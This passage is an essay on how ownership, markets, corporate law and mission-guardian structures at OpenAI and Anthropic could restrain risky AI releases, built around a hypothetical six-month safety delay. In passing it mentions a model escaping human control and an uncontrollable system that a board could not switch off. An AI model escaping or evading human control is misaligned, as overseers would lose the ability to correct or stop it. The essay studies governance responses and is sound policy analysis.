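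Overlapping ownership of this kind is common. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, any two competitors in an industry have a more than 90% chance of sharing an investor that owns at least 5% of each. But index funds can't own every company in the AI race, because OpenAI and DeepSeek have no publicly traded shares. If the listed developers slowed down and an unlisted one didn't, the funds could lose the profits without avoiding the disaster. Gordon reports that the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock raised a similar objection to Condon's example, since state-owned oil companies could replace whatever Exxon stopped producing.

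Common owners can also profit from restraint that makes nobody safer. Condon compares a coordinated cut in oil production to a carbon tax whose proceeds go to oil companies, because customers pay more for less oil. Similarly, if the listed AI developers all delayed new models, they might compete less on price and charge more for existing ones. An index fund manager's support for a pause would therefore be weak evidence that the pause was necessary. Competition authorities would also have reason to investigate investors who arranged such a delay.

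### What prices can reveal about catastrophe

Even investors who never vote could restrain a reckless developer by paying less for its shares. The Korea Times reports that analysts expect Anthropic's share price to serve as a gauge of the wider AI sector. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that standard disclosures about AI systems would help investors judge their risks. They value an investment as its average return minus a penalty for uncertainty. They acknowledge that this average covers only the investor's own return and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it.

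A company's share price can give early warning of a disaster that would hurt the company but leave markets working. A trader who foresees the disaster can borrow shares, sell them at $100 and buy them back at $40 afterwards, making $60 a share before costs. If enough traders do this, the price falls before the disaster, which alerts everyone else.

If the disaster would kill everybody, the trader has no such opportunity, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. If the disaster doesn't happen, the trader has still paid a fee to borrow the shares. The bet pays only if other investors become frightened early enough for the trader to buy the shares back at a lower price.

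Fear of extinction also gives investors little reason to swap AI shares for other assets, because extinction would make cash and government bonds worthless too. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may sensibly keep the shares for the 90% of cases in which money still matters. But that person has a reason to save less and spend more now. If enough people did so, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

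A standard economic formula describes this effect:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures people's impatience, and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. It would be 11% if AI raised growth to 10%, or if growth stayed at 2% and the yearly chance of extinction rose to 8%.

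Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to ask whether markets expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would either greatly speed up growth or threaten extinction. In an earlier online post, they pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

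Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between AI and interest rates because economic growth can take different forms. People who expect AI to produce more of what they already buy may save less, while people who expect it to produce valuable new medicines may save more to afford them. Some people who fear extinction may also keep saving, since their savings would be useful only if they survive.

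Competition for wealth could strengthen the link between expectations of transformative AI and interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. In his main scenarios, one-year interest rates rose to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If his model is right, low interest rates are even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI is near.

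Actual interest rates have not been consistent with investors holding that belief. Long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, although news that transformative AI was closer should have raised them. In November 2026, the pricing of SpaceX's chip financing implied that comparable US government bonds yielded a little under 5% before adjusting for inflation.

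These rates offer little reassurance, because bond traders have no special knowledge of AI and those who expect extinction can't easily profit from correcting a mistaken price. A sharp rise could mean either that investors expected AI to make them rich or that they expected it to kill them, and it wouldn't show which developer was being careless.

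## What shareholder and stakeholder theories say about outsiders' losses

Index funds have reason to restrain a developer only if a disaster would hurt their other holdings. Directors could protect outsiders more directly by taking outsiders' losses into account, whoever owns the shares. Lawyers and economists have argued for about a century over whether directors should do this. Under shareholder primacy, directors run the company for its shareholders' benefit, while under stakeholder theory they weigh the interests of everyone the company affects.

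Early American law tied companies to public service. Before 1800, more than three-quarters of corporate charters went to businesses such as water suppliers, toll roads and canals, according to *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021). Limited liability seemed an extraordinary privilege that only a public benefit could justify. States later let any business incorporate without special permission. By the 1920s, most lawyers accepted that a company's main purpose was to make money for its shareholders, who kept limited liability even though it no longer depended on providing a public benefit.

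### A six-month delay

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and its safety staff ask for six more months of tests. Waiting would cost $20 billion in profit. It would also lower the chance that someone uses the model to kill a million people, from 0.5% to 0.1%. At $13 million per life, such an attack would do $13 trillion of harm. Courts would take all $1.5 trillion the developer had. The cost of waiting and the probabilities are invented.

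On average, the delay prevents $52 billion of harm. But shareholders can lose no more than $1.5 trillion in a disaster, so the lower risk is worth only $6 billion to them. The delay therefore leaves shareholders $14 billion worse off and outsiders $46 billion better off.

Shareholders who cared only about money would want the delay if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Someone who counted everybody's losses equally would want it if the reduction was more than about 0.15 points. Shareholder and stakeholder theories disagree about what directors should do when the reduction is between those two figures, as it is here.

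### Three arguments for putting shareholders first

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money on a public purpose. He compared this to a tax imposed by someone voters never chose, whereas they can remove legislators who tax them badly. He added that skill at running a company does not make anyone an expert on public policy. Owners who run their own business may give up profit for a good cause because the money is theirs.

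By this reasoning, the developer should release the model now. A chief executive who owned 10% of the company and ordered the delay would give up $1.4 billion of their own money and $12.6 billion of the other shareholders' money.

But releasing the model also imposes a loss on outsiders, who never agreed to it and did not elect the chief executive either. They face an extra $46 billion of harm on average. Friedman can treat the two losses differently only if the law has already settled how much risk a company may impose on strangers. His point about expertise is also weaker here. His example was executives who hold down prices to fight inflation, which they may not understand, whereas a developer probably knows more about its own model than any official does.

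Friedman's essay is also unclear about the limits on profit-seeking. Near the beginning, he names both law and ethical custom. At the end, quoting one of his earlier books, he mentions only the "rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. Most people would say it is wrong to endanger a million strangers for money, so ethical custom might require the delay. The pollution example suggests that Friedman would not have read ethical custom so broadly.

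Hansmann and Kraakman, in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), started from the interests of society as a whole and gave shareholders no more weight than anyone else. They argued that managers should still answer only to shareholders, because the alternatives had worked badly. Managers with wide discretion tended to serve themselves, and workers with seats on boards had too many conflicting interests to govern well. They thought other laws could protect everyone else: labour law for employees, product safety law for customers, and environmental law and injury suits for the public.

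Yet Hansmann and Kraakman also thought that injury law had a serious flaw. They called limited liability for harm to outsiders inefficient, because it encourages companies to take too many risks. They explained that the rule survives because future victims can't bargain with the company and, not knowing they will be harmed, rarely organise to change the law. This exception to their theory, which they considered fairly small, is large for an AI developer, whose worst accident could cost many times what the company is worth. They proposed making shareholders liable rather than giving directors a duty to outsiders.

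Michael Jensen, who developed the theory of agency cost with William Meckling, objected to giving managers several goals at once. Managers told to increase profits, wages and safety can't increase all three when they conflict. *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2001) argues that without a rule for choosing, managers have no real goal and nobody can hold them to account. Jensen wanted managers to pay attention to every group the company depends on, but to settle conflicts by choosing what would most increase the company's long-run value. He left it to the government to deal with losses to outsiders. In the example, he would favour the delay only if its benefits to the company, such as a better reputation, were worth more than $20 billion.

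A board could count outsiders' losses and still meet Jensen's objection. It could adopt a single formula that treated each dollar of expected harm to outsiders as, say, 50 cents of lost profit. Managers would then have one clear goal, but someone would have to choose the rate and hold managers to it.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) made the stakeholder approach popular among business scholars. Bebchuk and Tallarita quote his definition of a stakeholder as anyone "who can affect or is affected by" the achievement of an organisation's purpose. People who might die in an attack fit this definition, so managers who followed Freeman would have to consider them.

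The definition of a stakeholder does not determine how much outsiders' losses should count. Customers and employees are stakeholders too, and a six-month delay might hold up medical research that some customers would do with the new model, or lose employees their bonuses. Bebchuk and Tallarita complain that stakeholder theorists generally let managers decide both who counts and how to balance their interests. A board could therefore cite potential victims to defend delaying the release, or patients to defend going ahead.

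In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout started from the problem of how to govern a team whose members can't easily measure one another's contributions, which Alchian and Demsetz had illustrated with two men loading trucks. Employees, lenders and shareholders all put things into a company that they can't easily take out again, such as years spent learning its systems. If one group had full control, it could exploit the others. Blair and Stout therefore argued that all three groups benefit from handing control to an independent board. *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform* (Gatti and Ondersma, 2023) quotes a passage in which they describe directors as "mediating hierarchs" who keep everyone content enough to stay.

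This theory offers little to outsiders, because they contribute nothing to the team and can't threaten to leave it. A board that followed it would mainly ask whether safety staff would resign over an early release, or whether customers and investors would leave over a late one. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI fits the theory, because the people the board's mission was supposed to protect had no part in the bargaining.

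### Shareholders with ethical wishes

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agreed that a company should serve its shareholders but argued that shareholders care about more than money. Many of them buy electric cars or pay extra for fair-trade coffee. Hart and Zingales argued that someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would want a company she partly owns to do the same.

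Friedman's followers might reply that the company should earn as much as it can and let shareholders give the extra money to good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when a company is deciding whether to donate to charity, because shareholders can donate just as well themselves. But some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who spent the profits on gun control might achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

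Whether this applies to the six-month delay depends on the danger. If the danger is a biological attack, the $14 billion could pay for vaccines and outbreak detection systems, which might conceivably save more lives than the delay. If the danger is the model itself escaping human control, there may be nothing comparable to buy. Shareholders would also have to donate the money, and each would be tempted to leave that to the others.

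Hart and Zingales worked out when a shareholder would vote for the more careful option:

λ > (profit given up) ÷ (harm prevented)

Here λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the shareholder puts on a dollar of harm to other people. The delay costs $14 billion and prevents $46 billion of harm to outsiders, so a shareholder would vote for it if λ were above about 0.3. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose about $93, and their proportional part of the prevented harm would be about $307.

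Hart and Zingales make the important assumption that people feel responsible for a company's harm only in proportion to their shareholding. If a small shareholder felt responsible for all $46 billion, even a very slight concern for strangers would outweigh $93. Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for outcomes they help to decide, so they are willing to own shares in a harmful company if nobody asks them to vote on what it does.

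### Amoral drift

This limited sense of responsibility can make a company more harmful than most of its shareholders want. Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that can make $100 by operating cleanly, or $150 by causing $60 of pollution damage. Suppose most shareholders would vote for the clean option. A buyer who cares only about money offers to buy the whole company for $120, and warns that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the company at $110.

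Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold at the $120 rate can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds, she has avoided being forced out at $110. Either way, she does better by selling, and she hardly feels responsible because her shares would not have changed the outcome. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the buyer gets the company. He makes $30 and outsiders suffer $60 of harm.

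A well-meaning buyer can't profitably do the reverse, because he would have to pay $150 for a polluting company that would be worth only $100 once he cleaned it up. Since takeovers push companies only in the harmful direction, Hart and Zingales predicted an "amoral drift", in which listed companies gradually stop caring about the harm they do. Directors may also give up costly precautions to raise the share price before a hostile bidder appears.

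Hart and Zingales thought this drift had weakened. American law now makes it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and takeover defences usually require a bidder to win a vote. A shareholder who votes has to imagine that her vote might be decisive, so she considers the harm. Some drift may continue because directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

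Nobody could take over Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta or Alphabet against the founders' wishes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore focuses on the pressure from employees and business partners who hold large stakes. Founder control also blocks the remedy Hart and Zingales preferred, a shareholder vote on a company's main ethical choices. In their model, a founder with full control applies the same test as any other shareholder. Whether the six-month delay happens at such a company therefore depends on whether its founders' λ is above 0.3, regardless of the other shareholders' ethical wishes.

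It is also unclear how much profit shareholders would give up. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales pointed to a sharp rise in environmental and social campaigns by shareholders, some of which might reduce a company's value. But the 2024 votes on AI at Meta and Alphabet were only about inexpensive reports, not about giving up $14 billion.

A rival can change whether the delay is worthwhile, even for people who care a great deal about outsiders. Suppose another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, so the delay would lower the total chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points. The delay would then prevent $13 billion of harm at a cost of $20 billion, and would be worthwhile only if the rival waited too. A second dangerous model usually adds some risk, so McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) go too far when they argue in *The Promise and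 Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that one developer's caution does no good if its competitors rush ahead. Hart and Zingales left open whether a company may morally do harm that a competitor would otherwise do.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

Ordinary Delaware law governs Alphabet and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, but as public benefit corporations they have a duty to balance interests. SpaceX is a Texas company.

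Delaware's courts favour shareholders in principle. The clearest case is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), which concerned the classified advertising site craigslist. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service and charged for very few advertisements. eBay owned more than a quarter of the company. To preserve craigslist's culture, the controlling shareholders adopted a takeover defence that limited how many shares eBay could hold or sell as a block. The court struck down the defence, holding that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders and can't use their powers for a purpose that openly rejects that aim.

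In practice, directors have much more freedom than that suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted honestly, with enough information and in the company's interest. A shareholder who can't show otherwise will lose the case, even if the decision lost the company a lot of money. In *eBay*, the judge did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements.

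Hart and Zingales describe how executives misunderstand their legal duty to shareholders. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, raised the price of one medicine fifty-fold and said that Delaware law required him to maximise shareholders' returns. But he could have refused to raise the price on the ground that the increase would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

A board could justify the six-month delay in the same way. It could record that a disaster would destroy the company and that customers value caution, and a judge would be very unlikely to check whether those benefits were worth $6 billion or $20 billion. If the board recorded that it was taking $14 billion from shareholders purely to help strangers, it would risk a lawsuit based on *eBay*. The business judgment rule would also protect a board that studied the danger and released the model anyway.

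Directors may not break the law, however profitable that would be. In 2011, shareholders sued the directors of Massey Energy after an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people. The judge wrote that Delaware "does not charter law breakers". If a statute required the six months of tests, directors who knowingly skipped them would be disloyal to the company even if skipping them made it richer.

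Directors lose much of their freedom when they sell the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the board of a cosmetics company favoured one bidder partly because it had promised to protect the company's lenders. Delaware's supreme court ruled that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for shareholders. If two buyers offered cash for an AI developer and only one would keep the delay, directors would generally have to take the higher offer. The buyer that would keep the delay expects $14 billion less from the company, so the other buyer would usually outbid it.

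Some other states' laws are more favourable to stakeholders. Gatti and Ondersma quote a 2022 draft by the American Law Institute, a body that summarises American law. According to the draft, a company's core objective in every state is to increase its economic value, but states differ on whether this is for shareholders alone or may also be for a wider group.

### Whether directors use the freedom to help others

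Stakeholder theory would help outsiders only if it changed what directors do, and Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that it generally doesn't. Directors and chief executives usually own shares, and their pay and careers depend partly on the share price, so they gain little from helping anyone else at shareholders' expense.

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which executives who ran companies worth more than $11 trillion promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most had signed without asking their boards, and that their companies' governance guidelines mostly still put shareholders first. The executives would probably have consulted their boards if they had expected the promise to cost much money.

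Better evidence comes from laws most states passed in the 1980s and 1990s that let directors consider employees and other groups when deciding whether to sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined the terms on which 105 listed companies in 18 of these states were sold to private equity firms, which often cut costs. Shareholders received more than the market price, and the companies' leaders often negotiated payments or future jobs for themselves. In 95% of the sales, the leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and in the rest, employees had no right to enforce the limits. The terms included almost no protection for customers, suppliers, creditors or the environment.

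Bebchuk and colleagues doubted that directors had acted as they did because they were unsure what the laws allowed or feared that shareholders would reject the sale. But a sale is a hard test of whether directors will protect stakeholders, because they are about to give up control and any promise to employees may lower the price. The laws also allowed directors to help stakeholders but didn't require it. The study is therefore strong evidence that permission alone achieves little in a sale, but weaker evidence about how directors treat outsiders while they run a company, or about founders whom shareholders can't dismiss.

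William Savitt, a lawyer at Wachtell Lipton, and the legal scholar Aneil Kovvali replied in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021). They wrote that in their daily work they see business leaders under too much pressure to raise share prices and quarterly earnings, at the expense of their companies and society. They accepted that stakeholder governance would not solve every problem, but thought companies needed it to keep the public's trust and that doing nothing should not be an option.

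Savitt and Kovvali's experience is relevant, but it does not explain why directors who were free to protect employees so rarely did. Bebchuk and Tallarita want stronger laws, such as carbon taxes and protections for workers, so Savitt and Kovvali are also wrong to describe them as wanting to do nothing. Savitt's firm, Wachtell Lipton, advises corporate boards, which benefit from less shareholder pressure. The firm had already urged companies to abandon shareholder primacy, as it recalled in *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020).

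Bebchuk and Tallarita's more serious charge is that promises to stakeholders do harm by making new laws seem unnecessary. Kovvali later challenged the idea that reformers face a "stark choice" between changing companies from within and regulating them from outside. Gatti and Ondersma, whom he had criticised for holding that view, defended themselves in *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Jotwell lists among the arguments for stakeholder governance that business law is flexible and cheap to use, and that the political system can't provide adequate solutions. If the political system is that weak, voluntary promises can't weaken it much further. Bebchuk and Tallarita's charge matters most where lawmakers are close to acting and a reassuring promise could persuade them to wait.

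### Where the theories disagree about the delay

If the delay cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points, it would save shareholders $30 billion at a cost of $20 billion, and a board following any of these theories would have good reason to order it. Any such board would also obey a law that required the delay. The table shows how the theories differ in the original example, where the delay cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.4 points and no law requires it.

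| Theory | What the board should do | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Release the model, unless ethical custom forbids it or the owners want to wait | The law already limits the risk to outsiders properly |
| Hansmann and Kraakman | Release | Regulation and injury suits protect outsiders |
| Jensen | Release | The government deals with outside losses |
| Freeman | Consider the potential victims, with no fixed answer | How much weight managers give them |
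| Blair and Stout | Whatever keeps employees, investors and other contributors together | Whether any of them insist on safety |
| Hart and Zingales | Delay, if the shareholders' typical λ is above about 0.3 | Shareholders care about strangers and can vote |

The three arguments for release all rely on someone outside the company to protect outsiders. Without that protection, the arguments show only that directors are the wrong people to fix the problem, not that releasing the model is good for society.

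Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. That reply is fair when voters have considered a proposal and rejected it, but less convincing when a new AI model creates a danger and legislators have not yet considered any precaution against it.

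### When the company helps write the law

Friedman's argument has another difficulty if the company lobbies on the laws meant to restrain it. Suppose legislators propose to require the six-month delay, which would cost shareholders $14 billion. A $100 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the law passing by just over 0.7 percentage points. Lobbying is legal and need not involve deception, so a manager who had to maximise profit within the rules of the game would have to try it. If the campaign lowered the chance by one percentage point, outsiders would be $460 million worse off on average.

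Potential victims have more to lose in total than the shareholders, but $46 billion spread over eight billion people is less than $6 each, so few of them would write to a legislator about it. Hansmann and Kraakman gave much the same explanation for why limited liability has survived.

Friedman could not consistently ask managers not to lobby against a good law if the lobbying is profitable. In his essay, he complains that executives who talk about social responsibility damage the foundations of a free society, but he declines to tell them to stop if the talk is profitable, because that would itself be a call for social responsibility. The same reasoning applies to lobbying. He could avoid this conclusion only by saying that "ethical custom" forbids such lobbying, and his theory would then depend mostly on that vague phrase.

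Hart and Zingales can answer more easily, because shareholders who care about outsiders could vote to forbid the lobbying. In a 2019 lecture, Zingales asked whether the investor Carl Icahn should refrain from lobbying even if that lowered the value of his investments.

AI developers lobby on safety laws. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, and may have sincerely believed this. In 2025 Anthropic supported a narrower California law. Lobbying by developers therefore does not always weaken the rules, but the most careful company will not necessarily be the most persuasive.

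Tallarita, who had criticised stakeholder governance with Bebchuk, concluded after the events at OpenAI that no form of corporate governance could replace public control of catastrophic AI risks. According to Board Agenda, he argued in December 2023 that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, but that nobody had yet found a reliable way to keep out the profit motive. Independent directors would not be enough, he argued, because they would also need a reason to pursue the social goal. If an AI system became uncontrollable, even a careful board would be too late to switch it off. He thought good governance could help for a time, especially if it made safety profitable, but that governments would have to take over.

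This is persuasive about the limits of boards, since a government can bind every developer in its territory and a board can bind only one. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that officials may know too little about AI, that companies may gain too much influence over them or move abroad, and that states in an arms race may become the most dangerous developers. They suggest combining public and private control, for example by letting regulators appoint one or a few of a developer's directors. In the six-month example, such a director could tell the regulator about the safety staff's request before the model came out, but could not order the delay without persuading the rest of the board.

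## Charters that let a trust, a foundation or founders overrule investors

Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company could sue, and might win, if its board recorded that it was delaying a model purely to protect the public. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce that risk by being public benefit corporations (PBCs). Each has also given power over its board to a mission guardian, a person or body without an ordinary investor's stake that can overrule investors for the sake of a stated purpose.

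### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the trust's design. In the example of the six-month delay, a PBC's board could openly weigh the $46 billion gain to outsiders against the $14 billion loss to shareholders.

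The law does not fix how much each interest should count. Courts accept the directors' balance if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that released the model at once could probably defend that choice too, perhaps by pointing to patients who would benefit. PBC law therefore permits caution but does little to require it.

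Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's latest valuation, 2% is worth $25 billion. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so about 20,600 shares would have been enough. A campaign group could afford that, and so could 200 people with $10,000 each, but they would still have to persuade a court that the board's decision was indefensible.

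People who might be hurt by a model can't sue under PBC law unless they also own shares. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit. This limit is practical because an AI developer affects nearly everyone, and some people would sue to delay a release while others sued to force it. Outsiders have to rely on other laws, as a coalition of advocacy groups has done in accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

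A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have anyone check it. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has needed only an ordinary majority vote to give up that status, unless its charter requires more. The main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is that PBC law lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic says it created the trust to give directors a reason to strike the right balance between the public's interests and those of shareholders.

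### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors of its PBC has also been able to veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block the PBC's actions on safety and security, including the release of a model. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the PBC's directors must ignore investors' interests on these subjects.

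That rule favours outsiders more than the ordinary balancing duty does. Directors who followed the rule strictly would order the six-month delay even if it cost shareholders $14 billion and spared outsiders only $1 billion of harm.

The rule was one of the conditions on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring. They could set conditions because they can go to court to enforce a charity's purpose. They also required the safety committee to remain part of the foundation. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the PBC's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the PBC's board. It must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

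Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the PBC's board. Most of the people who are supposed to check the business therefore also direct it. A director who has approved a launch date on the PBC's board is badly placed to object to it on the foundation's board. A second director who sat only on the foundation's board would help a little, but the others could still outvote the two.

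Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that OpenAI's new board is any more constrained than the one that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Altman selected the current directors, Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more directors, the chief executives of Nubank and Bank of New York Mellon, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Their experience should be more useful for a stock market listing than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

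If the foundation neglected its purpose, the attorneys general would be the public's main protection. Both are elected officials with many other duties, and they depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and donor to it, sued it, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. The attorneys general can also agree to relax their conditions. Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to because investors disliked its structure. He was less worried that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the conditions on safety still applied.

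### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The seven founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on the other three. If those three directors vote together, they need only one of the trust's four to form a majority. Some decisions require more than a simple majority of the board, Gioino reports, which makes it harder for the trust's directors to act alone.

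The trust can't block a model or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out, but it could replace its four directors with people who would dismiss him. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Her view looks stronger now, because the trust had elected only one of five directors at the time and has four today.

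Serving trustees choose new ones after consulting the directors and the chief executive. As Morley and his co-authors described the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and can ask the company for information, though it may withhold customers' secrets or refuse a request that would cost far more than it was worth. Legally, the trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries. Only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce it, so potential victims have no more standing than under PBC law.

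Few of the people in these positions are known for work on AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to run the US central bank. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, welcomed Bernanke for his experience of how economies react to upheaval. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan does have experience in an industry that must show its products are safe before selling them.

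The founders decide by majority how to cast their special share, with one vote each, so any four of them control it. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes. But the share keeps its full voting power when founders leave, so if only three remained, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote.

The share lapses only after at least five founders have gone. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The process takes about a year and a half. The trust would still elect most of the board, while ordinary shareholders would gain control of the remaining seats. They would have to wait to fill them, because directors would then serve three-year terms, with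 only about a third up for election each year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside the founders |
| Guardian's financial stake | 26% in October 2025 | None for the trust; about 10% for the founders |
| Directors the guardian elects | All | Four of seven for the trust; the founders control the vote on the rest |
| Power to stop a model directly | Yes, through the safety committee | No, only through the board |
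| Who chooses new guardians | The foundation's directors | The trustees |

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors could change the trust's powers or end the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The required majority grew over time. Morley and his co-authors described this power as a failsafe for shareholders, and Fried and Reiter called it a "kill switch".

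*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the size of the required majority, and warned that investors who cared mainly about profit might reach it easily. The threat of such a vote might be enough to make trustees obedient. AI Lab Watch later examined the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and was slightly reassured. One route, which applied until November 2025, required a majority of the founders' voting shares and a majority of an early class of investors' shares, among other votes, so investors could not have used it against the founders' wishes.

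According to thezvi's close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors probably can't do so alone any more, because in any vote that includes the founders' special share, all the other shareholders together have 49.9%, well short of a supermajority. Fried described the investors' power to overrule the trust in June, before the prospectus was public, and his expectation that they would "dump" reckless guardians no longer fits well.

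The power to overrule a trust has a different effect when founders hold it. Investors would be most likely to use it against a trust that was too careful with their money. Founders might use it for that reason too, or because the trust had tried to dismiss one of them. They would need support from employees, who joined with managers to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023.

The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people with less personal wealth at stake, although their chosen charities would still benefit from a higher share price. The Class E shares lapse when the founders' share does. The trust could then become much harder to overrule just as the people who designed it were leaving.

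### Guardians who do too little or too much

Trustees who own no shares lose nothing if they insist on a delay that costs shareholders $14 billion and saves outsiders only $1 billion, or if they fail to call for one that would cost shareholders the same and save outsiders $46 billion. Critics disagree about which mistake is more likely.

The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little. Nobody rewards them for blocking a profitable model, and founders, investors and employees with stock can make their lives unpleasant if they try. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* made this argument about employees and business partners. Guardians also have to rely on information selected mostly by the company's managers to recognise danger.

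Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and the guardians' own cause. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who choose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with their mission.

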